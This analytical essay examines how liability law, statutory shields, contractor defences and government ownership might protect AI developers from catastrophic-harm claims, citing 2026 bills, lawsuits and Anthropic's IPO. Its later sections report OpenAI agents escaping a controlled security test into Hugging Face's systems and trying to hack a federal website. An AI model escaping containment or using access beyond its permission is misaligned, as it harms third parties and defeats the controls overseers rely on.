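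Being important did not let any of the three companies escape most of its liability for the disaster it caused. Governments gave the companies time or money to pay, and victims received far more than they would have if the companies had closed. But when a company couldn't afford the whole bill, people who had not caused the harm bore much of the rest.

Electricity companies are unusually well placed to pay damages over decades. Households in Tokyo or San Francisco need power lines and can't easily choose different ones, so governments could count on their payments continuing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers can leave, and if a disaster drove them away, the developer might have no income to pay victims with, even if a government kept it in business for that purpose. The government might do better to sell the developer's models and computers quickly and give the money to the victims.

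Three famous cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. A different choice of cases would give a darker picture. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant's owner, settled for $470 million. Liability was also unusually easy to establish in the three cases, because investigators could trace the oil to one well, the radiation to one plant and the fires to particular power lines. Harm done with an AI model can be much harder to trace.

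It is even harder to tell from these cases whether liability made companies more careful. Before the 2010 Gulf spill, BP had already pleaded guilty over a 2005 refinery explosion that killed 15 people, and PG&E was on probation when it started the Camp Fire. Those earlier penalties were tiny compared with what the companies later owed, so they may have been too small to change the companies' behavior. A comparison of disasters also leaves out any company that became more careful after a first accident and never had a second.

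## Protection by statute, contract and public ownership

California limited what its utilities must repay only after fires had bankrupted one of them. Congress protected nuclear power in advance, passing the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, before the country's first full-scale nuclear power plant had started up. The act caps what the industry must pay for an accident but guarantees that money up to the cap will be available to victims. The liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois in 2026 included no such guarantee.

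### The Price-Anderson Act

Money for victims of a nuclear accident comes in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
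| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that melted down pays the same $100 million per reactor, so if it owns only that one, it pays 1% of the damage.

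In return, owners must carry as much insurance as insurers will sell them. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the second layer would take more than six years to pay out in full, and victims of a large accident might wait a long time for compensation.

If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Until it decided, victims would bear the excess. They couldn't claim on their own insurance, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. TEPCO has paid about $80 billion in compensation for Fukushima, roughly five times the American cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would rise to $47.8 billion for an accident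 at three reactors on one site, as at Fukushima, which is about 60% of what TEPCO has paid.

Supporters of the act contend that victims would do worse without it. No insurer would cover the whole risk, since the market offers at most $500 million per site. If a utility faced unlimited claims, a bad enough accident would bankrupt it, and victims would have to compete for what was left. The act gives them a secure source of money, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay much later or not at all. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the nuclear regulator, Congress also wanted the act to bring private companies into the industry, because the prospect of enormous claims was keeping them out.

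The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports the claim about quick payment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, money was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurers advanced living expenses to the families, and some later returned what they hadn't spent. The last lawsuits didn't end until 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, around half of what they had available. The act worked fairly well for this small accident, but it remains untested on a large one, since no American accident has reached the second layer.

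### What the cap is worth

A liability cap saves reactor owners money even if no accident happens, because they don't have to insure against damage above the cap. Economists have tried to estimate this saving using the price of the insurance that owners do buy.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the Price-Anderson Act was worth $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the liability cap to about $7 billion in 1988. They used premiums for the first $160 million of cover to infer how much insurers expected to pay for smaller accidents, and took the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They then fitted a curve to estimate how likely damage of each size in between would be, and calculated the act's value from the part of the curve above the cap.

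In a short comment on that paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that its estimate was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The corrected figure would be roughly $2 million to $6 million a year per reactor. That is about 1% or less of a large reactor's electricity sales, which are several hundred million dollars a year. The Congressional Budget Office similarly concluded in 2008 that ending the protection would probably raise the cost of nuclear power by no more than 1%.

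Anthony Heyes later warned against relying on either academic estimate, including his own. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he explained that both assume insurers know the true risk of a catastrophe and charge accordingly, but nobody knows that risk. He thought the true subsidy could well be ten times his own estimate. The same method would be even harder to apply to AI developers, because insurers have almost no record of serious AI accidents on which to base prices.

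Horst (2006) argues in *The Economics of Nuclear Power* that such estimates can also be too high because they compare the cap with full payment. Without a cap, a company could still escape part of the bill by going bankrupt. Suppose a utility worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage and the law caps its liability at $10 billion. The cap saves the owners $10 billion, because they could not have lost more than $20 billion without it. Comparing the cap with full payment would put the saving at $90 billion, but the other $80 billion would have fallen on victims or taxpayers anyway.

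A small subsidy can still weaken the incentive to be careful. In the earlier worked example, the company stopped spending on care once its owners expected to lose no more than $20 billion in an accident. The nuclear cap is lower than that, and each owner pays only a fraction of it. But a reactor owner whose plant melts down also loses the plant, regardless of the cap. A developer whose model helped an attacker might still have all its computers, so a similar cap would remove more of its reason to be careful.

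Regulation can make up for some of the lost incentive. In Horst's model, a liability cap can even reduce accidents if the regulator makes companies put the money they save into safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and can shut one down. Heyes doubted that regulators could fully replace liability, because operators always keep some discretion over safety. In an interview quoted by the trade publication PPC Land (2026), Weil argues that scientists broadly know which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such agreement about AI. Weil says that if a government took on the largest AI risks without strong regulation, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

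The act's history also shows that a liability shield doesn't always mean an industry has become too important to fail. In 1957 nuclear power produced almost no electricity, and Congress protected it because it was weak and might never have grown without help. Lawmakers expected the protection to last ten years, according to Heyes, but have extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when they made it available to new reactors until the end of 2065. By 2024 the industry had become a major source of electricity, and its supporters could argue that the country depended on it. An AI developer could likewise win protection while it is young and promising, then keep it because it has become vital.

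### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered giving AI developers a shield in 2026, when Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444. It would have applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, such a developer would generally not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to have caused the harm, or materially helped to cause it, in one of two ways:

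- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its safety tests. It could black out trade secrets in both documents. It could also skip both for a new model if it didn't foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

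Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious danger and ignoring it. A developer that misses a danger any competent competitor would have caught is usually only negligent. For now, American victims can rely only on negligence, so the bill would have removed nearly every claim they could bring after a large disaster.

The Illinois bill would not have affected claims over smaller disasters. If a negligent developer's model helped someone make a chemical weapon, the families of the dead could have sued if it killed 99 people and hurt nobody else, but not if it killed 100. A developer would therefore have had more reason to prevent a moderate disaster than a very large one. The Price-Anderson Act also gives nuclear plant owners less reason to worry about the largest accidents, but it makes them contribute to a fund of about $16 billion and give up most of their defences. The Illinois bill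 would have given AI developers a new defence without requiring a fund.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for supporting the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's policy team, testified that different rules in different states could create friction without making people much safer, and that state laws should help the country move towards a single federal system. A spokesperson added that the bill focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither reason depends on OpenAI's importance to the economy, and the bill would have protected any company that spent enough on one model, however little the economy relied on that company.

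Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state policy told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that a transparency law should hold developers accountable and not give them "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a different bill that would have required developers to publish safety plans and pay for certain harms to children. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that courts don't usually require proof of intent or recklessness when an activity is highly dangerous. Weil called the bill Anthropic opposed "pretty indefensible" because it offered nearly complete protection in return for very little.

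Illinois politicians were not eager to pass it either. Its sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project reported that 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. After the bill missed several deadlines, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The full Senate had still not voted on it.

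Instead, the legislature passed Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets reporting standards for large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It also requires a yearly outside audit. Only state officials can enforce it, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Victims therefore can't sue a developer for breaking the law, but they keep their existing negligence claims. If a developer ignored its auditor, a victim could also try to use that as evidence of negligence.

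The clearest attempt to shield AI developers from catastrophic liability failed even though the most prominent developer backed it and the technology was already spreading quickly in the state. This is some evidence that AI companies can't get whatever protection they ask for. But one state's refusal is weak evidence of what Congress would do, especially after a disaster had put a developer's survival in doubt.

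### What Congress proposed in 2026

Congress could do more than any state to limit lawsuits, because most American tort law is state law, which federal law can override, or "preempt". In a nonbinding framework published in March, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects national security. The proposals that followed in Congress differ considerably in how they might affect private suits.

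In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

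On that wording, an ordinary negligence claim would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everybody, not just AI developers. A state law that made developers strictly liable for harm caused by their models would be less likely to survive. A developer's lawyers might also argue that a claim about careless training concerns development and one about careless release concerns deployment. A family whose relative died in a cyberattack might then spend years arguing about which kind of claim it had brought.

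In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a system in which the Commerce Department would write the rules, review developers' reports of safety incidents and license independent auditors, whom the very largest developers would have to hire. In any negligence suit that went ahead, a developer that had passed its audit could use it to show that it had taken reasonable care, while one that had ignored a warning would find it much harder to argue this.

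Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill by September, according to Reuters reporting summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text.

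Whether the Senate bill protects developers depends less on how strict its duty of care is than on who can enforce it. Anyone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them such a duty, so creating one by statute would help victims only if they could use it in court. If Congress let only a federal agency enforce the duty and overrode state claims about the same conduct, the victims of a disaster would lose their own suits and depend on officials to act for them. If it left state claims alone, victims could use a developer's violation of the federal standard as evidence of negligence.

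In October a House Democrat released draft legislation to help people harmed by AI systems claim damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Democrats' victory in November's House elections improves the draft's chances there in 2027. It would still have to pass the Senate and get either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he opposes AI regulation in general.

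A company that sells the same model in fifty states has an ordinary reason to want one set of rules, as makers of cars and medical devices do, so preemption does not prove special treatment. A better sign that lawmakers were acting because of developers' systemic importance would be a clause that protected only the largest developers, or lawmakers arguing that a lawsuit could bring down the economy. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act instead impose more duties on large developers than on others.

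### Protection that comes with government work

Developers could get some protection without any new law, by working for the government. The best-known example comes from a 1983 crash in which a Marine helicopter went into the sea off Virginia. The pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, part of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000.

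In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that federal law could block such claims. A military contractor escapes liability for a defective design if

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them;
- and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the military often has to trade safety against other goals, and that juries should not second-guess those choices by making the contractor pay. It added the third condition so that contractors would not gain from withholding what they know about risks. Both Boeing and the maker of a single part can use the defence, so it doesn't depend on a company's size or on how badly the country needs the company.

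An AI developer would often struggle to meet the first condition. If the Defense Department bought access to a general-purpose chatbot, the developer would have designed the product for everybody, and even the developer can't specify exactly how such a model will behave. The defence would work better for a model built to military requirements, such as one that identifies ships in satellite images, if officers had set the acceptable error rate and approved the test results.

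The Defense Production Act, which the Defense Department threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, also protects companies from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act. In the simplest case, the government orders a factory to fill a military order first, and an airline whose planes arrive late as a result can't collect damages. It is less clear how far the act protects a company from claims by injured people who had no contract with it. If the government had forced Anthropic to remove a safeguard and somebody died as a result, the company would have had a serious argument that the order protected it. It would still have had to show that the death resulted from obeying the order and not from some other flaw in the model.

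Under an indemnity, unlike immunity, victims can still win damages, but the government pays the damages for the contractor. The Energy Department indemnifies the companies that run its nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. It can also fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal charges for knowingly and willfully breaking them. A 1958 law lets the Defense Department and some other agencies indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". Indemnity is much better for victims than immunity, but both relieve the contractor of the cost, so the incentive to be careful has to come from fines and criminal charges like these.

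The government may not reimburse companies for liability costs unless it has promised to in writing. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military used in Vietnam, agreed in 1984 to pay veterans $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, later asked the government to repay their shares, partly because it had ordered them to produce the chemical under the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that the act might give a company a defence but did not require the government to reimburse it.

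These protections would cover only a small part of what the leading AI developers do. If a model that OpenAI sold to the public helped a criminal attack a hospital, the army's use of the same model wouldn't protect OpenAI from liability. The protections would matter much more if the government became the main customer for the most powerful models, or began to direct how developers trained them.

### Would a government shareholder go easier?

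In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and make the public their partner. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It would be a beautiful thing." Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left a few days earlier. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

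Trump returned to the idea in a TIME interview published on October 1, which Stan (2026) summarizes in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He noted how much money the government had made on its 10% stake in Intel.

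These remarks suggest that Trump wanted the public to share in the industry's profits, which is different from wanting to save a company whose failure would be dangerous. OpenAI's reasons for offering shares are harder to know. It might have hoped for political goodwill. A government shareholder could also reassure lenders, which would fit Leicht's argument about the value of seeming too big to fail.

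A small stake gives the government little financial reason to avoid fining a company. Suppose it owns 5% of a developer and fines the developer $1 billion. If the company's value falls by the same amount, the government loses $50 million on its shares but collects $1 billion, leaving it $950 million better off. If a court instead awards $1 billion to victims in a private lawsuit, the government loses $50 million and receives nothing. It would therefore have more reason to support a law that blocked victims' claims than to give up its own. With a stake like the 79.9% it took in AIG, it would lose about $800 million on the same award.

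The political incentive may be stronger than the financial one, because Trump boasts about the profit on Intel and would not want to announce a loss on OpenAI. Yet in the same TIME interview, when asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into federal websites, he warned that AI companies "could have penalties that are not going to be acceptable to them". He then added that he didn't have to destroy the industry.

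Some evidence suggests that governments go easier on organizations they own. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public facilities broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. But most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and regulators may see little point in fining a town whose taxpayers would have to pay. A technology company in which the federal government owned 5% would be in a very different position.

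General Motors is a closer comparison. The Treasury held most of its shares after the 2009 rescue and sold the last of them in December 2013. Two months later GM began recalling cars with ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, a defect that a compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials considered reports of airbag failures in some of these cars in 2010, while the government owned most of the company, and decided not to investigate. They had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned none of it, so the 2010 decision does not by itself suggest favouritism.

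The terms of GM's rescue are better evidence that public ownership can hurt victims. The government paid for a new company to buy GM's best assets through the bankruptcy court. The new company took responsibility for accidents after the sale, but people already injured by GM cars could claim only against the old one, which couldn't pay its debts in full. A private buyer would have wanted the same terms, and bankruptcy courts often allow them. But here the government was in effect the buyer, so it saved money by leaving those claims behind, and it was the one party that could easily have paid them. In 2016 an appeals court let some owners of cars with faulty switches sue the new GM, because nobody had told them about the defect before the sale.

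Japan's experience with TEPCO shows that a government can own a company and still be strict with it. The state needs the company's profits to recover what it spent on Fukushima. Yet in 2021 the nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from running its largest remaining plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban until the end of 2023. Parliament had made the regulator independent after the accident, so the officials who wanted TEPCO to earn money could not order it to lift the ban.

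If the federal government owned part of an AI developer, the officials managing its shares would answer to the same president as the departments responsible for prosecuting and regulating the developer. The Justice Department would decide on any federal charges, and the Commerce Department would oversee developers under the FRONTIER Act. State prosecutors and private victims do not answer to the president. If Congress took away their power to sue while the government was buying shares, the only people left to hold the developer to account would work for one of its owners.

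## What has happened so far when AI developers were blamed for harm

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a private lawsuit after it copied their books from pirate websites. This is the largest known payment over the making of an AI model. Families have also sued over the deaths of chatbot users, and four nonprofits have asked a court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models.

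| Case | Claim | Stage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Copying pirated books | Settled in 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies and related suits | Chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths or self-harm | Settled in January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Raine v. OpenAI and others like it | ChatGPT contributed to deaths and mental distress | Pending | None yet |
| Public Citizen and others against five developers | Developing the most advanced models is unlawful | Filed in November 2026 | None; the plaintiffs want an order to stop |

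### Half a million pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without payment, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He then let the writers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the case eventually covered about half a million books.

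American copyright law sets damages per work, so the authors didn't have to prove how much money they had lost. The normal minimum is $750, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. For half a million books, damages could range from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so it could easily have paid the minimum, but the maximum might have bankrupted it.

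Anthropic asked an appeals court to stop the case from proceeding as a class action. Two trade groups supported it, warning that such class actions could ruin the AI industry and damage America's technological competitiveness. Anthropic also asked the trial judge, William Alsup, to pause the case in the meantime. He refused, writing that if Anthropic lost big, it would be because what it had done wrong was also big. The parties settled before the appeals court ruled.

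The settlement came to about $3,000 per book, four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. It was less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation but more than three months of its sales, which were then about $5 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the $1.5 billion settlement would equal about eight days of revenue.

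The case against Anthropic was about copying books, not a safety failure, and it was unusually easy to prove because Anthropic had kept the files. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the model contributed to the death, and they could not claim a fixed minimum in damages.

### Suits over users' deaths

The first important ruling on a chatbot user's death came in a case against Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution.

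Conway also let some claims proceed against Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and a defective product. OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. So the case may depend as much on causation as on how carefully OpenAI tested the model.

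Many similar cases have followed. Axios counted a dozen suits accusing OpenAI of contributing to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. At least four date from October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In the fourth, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce her epilepsy medication before she died. Florida has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman.

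Even a long series of defeats would probably not threaten OpenAI's survival. If it lost a dozen cases at $50 million each, which is a high guess, the $600 million total would be less than five days' sales at the rate the Financial Times reported in October.

The suits may still have changed how the companies treat young users. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots before it settled. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, since legislators and regulators were pressing for similar changes.

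Conway's ruling is encouraging for victims, but it was an early decision by one federal judge, and state courts don't have to follow it. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a different kind of claim, from a radio host who said ChatGPT had defamed him. No court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable when a criminal uses its model to attack strangers, or when an AI agent does serious damage that nobody asked for.

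One pending case involves harm to someone who wasn't the user. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon wouldn't be users either, so they would benefit if her estate won.

### A suit to stop development

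In their suit, filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, the nonprofits ask a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would cost the companies much more than damages. The nonprofits point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026).

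The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. The complaint lists five such practices, including developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of the day after the filing, no judge had ruled and no company had responded.

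Before the court considers the question of catastrophe, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. California's highest court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by showing that it had to spend resources responding to the challenged practice.

If the case gets further, the companies could openly argue that they are too important to stop. A judge considering an order to stop them normally weighs the harm it would do to the defendants and the public. An order against all five would leave customers with no leading American developer to switch to for new models, and it would alarm lenders who have financed data centres. If the judge refused the order for those reasons, rather than because the nonprofits had lost no money, it would be the clearest example yet of a court sparing developers because the economy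 depends on them.

### The government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several federal websites. They had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered SEC accounts, seen confidential information or changed anything there. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that the agents also tried to hack the Education Department's website.

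Some headlines said that agents had infiltrated the government, which overstated what OpenAI disclosed about the SEC's websites, since anyone may read a public page. The attempt on the Education Department is more serious. But the account comes mainly from OpenAI, which had not finished its review, so the full story could be worse.

The disclosure followed a more damaging incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed some of its training and tightened its controls, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Officials often make such requests before deciding whether to investigate, and the requests don't commit them to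 further action.

Asked about the government websites three days after the disclosure, President Trump said AI companies could face penalties they would find unacceptable, but he announced none. In the same interview, Stan reports, he repeated that he opposes regulating AI because regulation could put companies out of business.

If federal prosecutors never charge OpenAI, that will be only weak evidence of favouritism, because a small company whose agents did the same thing might also escape punishment. The main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended what the agents did. At least one appeals court has also held that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't break that law.

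### Has anyone said a developer is too important?

No judge, regulator or prosecutor appears to have said publicly that a particular AI developer was too important to pursue, as Eric Holder once said of banks. Trump has come closest, though he was speaking about the whole industry. At the launch of his AI plan in July 2025, while the authors' copyright case against Anthropic was heading for trial, he said "You can't be expected to have a successful AI program" if you have to pay for everything a model reads, and added that China didn't pay.

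That was an argument for limiting liability because the country needs AI. Two months later, Anthropic still had to pay $1.5 billion in a private copyright suit, over which the president has no authority.

In another copyright case that summer, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. But he called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from AI, so they could find a way to pay for the books they needed.

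The administration has also shown that it is willing to hurt a leading developer. Two courts reached opposite results in its dispute with Anthropic over military use. In August 2026, a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

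The administration's punishment of Anthropic suggests that economic importance doesn't protect a developer from an angry government. But the administration was punishing the company for keeping restrictions on its models, so the case gives developers no reason to fear punishment for being careless.

Officials may also have reasons they haven't made public. Holder settled with HSBC in 2012, but the Treasury emails about the bank's importance didn't become public until 2016. If someone at the Justice Department advised caution over OpenAI this autumn, the public might not learn of it for years.

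### How investors and customers reacted

Anthropic went public in November 2026, after months of news about uncontrolled agents. When alarm about AI safety rose sharply in September, people involved in the sale said it would probably still happen that year (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

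Reports of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading differ widely. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the close, while *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. The share price fell during the day, but that explains only a small part of the gap, so the two reports probably used different share counts. Both figures are well above the $965 billion valuation at which Anthropic raised money in May.

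Investors were willing to buy despite the safety news. But the first-day rise doesn't show that they ignored it, because the offer price already reflected what they had read in the previous months. Without the incidents, the shares might have sold for $100. Buyers may also have thought that a company with a reputation for caution would gain from its rivals' mistakes.

They also worried about a bubble, rising financing costs and Democrats' promises to crack down on the industry, according to *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026). Only the last has much to do with safety. OpenAI had put off its own share sale, probably until 2027, so it had no share price that could fall when it disclosed what its agents had done.

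Customers seem to care more about how well a model works than about safety failures. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because Anthropic's models were disappointing and OpenAI had an impressive one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same quarter. If OpenAI lost any customers over the incident, it apparently gained more than enough to replace them.

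Market discipline over safety therefore looks weak so far. The incidents did little measurable financial damage, so lenders and shareholders had little reason to react, and no one has shown that they expect a rescue. Worried shareholders would also find it hard to change how Anthropic is run. Mowshowitz reports that its founders hold a special class of share that largely keeps them in control, so other shareholders can sell but can't easily replace the managers.

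### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to their value. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words to do so in the filing it published on October 26, while Meta had used 15,600. The risks Anthropic describes include catastrophic harm to humanity from models that criminals misuse or that act on their own.

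Anthropic told investors that misuse of its models could harm the company if its safeguards failed, and that a catastrophe might cost more than any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the company also warned that a serious incident involving another developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This risk comes from the shared reputation that Trout described. The filing also presents government partly as a danger, and the political risks that Nolan lists from it include nationalization.

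Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic did report one such sacrifice, delaying the training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

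The length is partly a legal precaution. Shareholders can sue the company if a filing like this is seriously misleading, even if the mistake was honest, but they can't easily sue over a risk that the filing described. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021, but their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, not to the families of crash victims.

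The same warnings could help victims. TEPCO's former executives escaped liability because judges decided they could not have foreseen the tsunami. Anthropic has told investors that criminals might use AI models to build chemical weapons, so it would struggle to argue in court that such an attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI has published no filing of this kind, but its executives have given similar warnings.

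### No ruinous claim from a disaster yet

No AI disaster has yet led to claims large enough to threaten a leading developer. The incidents that alarmed people most in 2026 caused little financial damage, and OpenAI could afford to lose the lawsuits brought over deaths. Officials have not had to choose between compensating victims and keeping a developer in business.

Anthropic could now pay for a much larger disaster than it could in 2025. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion of cash in Anthropic's October filing, and the share sale added $81.3 billion. After the company pays the $70.7 billion it owes over the next year, a disaster that cost $65 billion, as BP's did, would use up roughly half of what remains.

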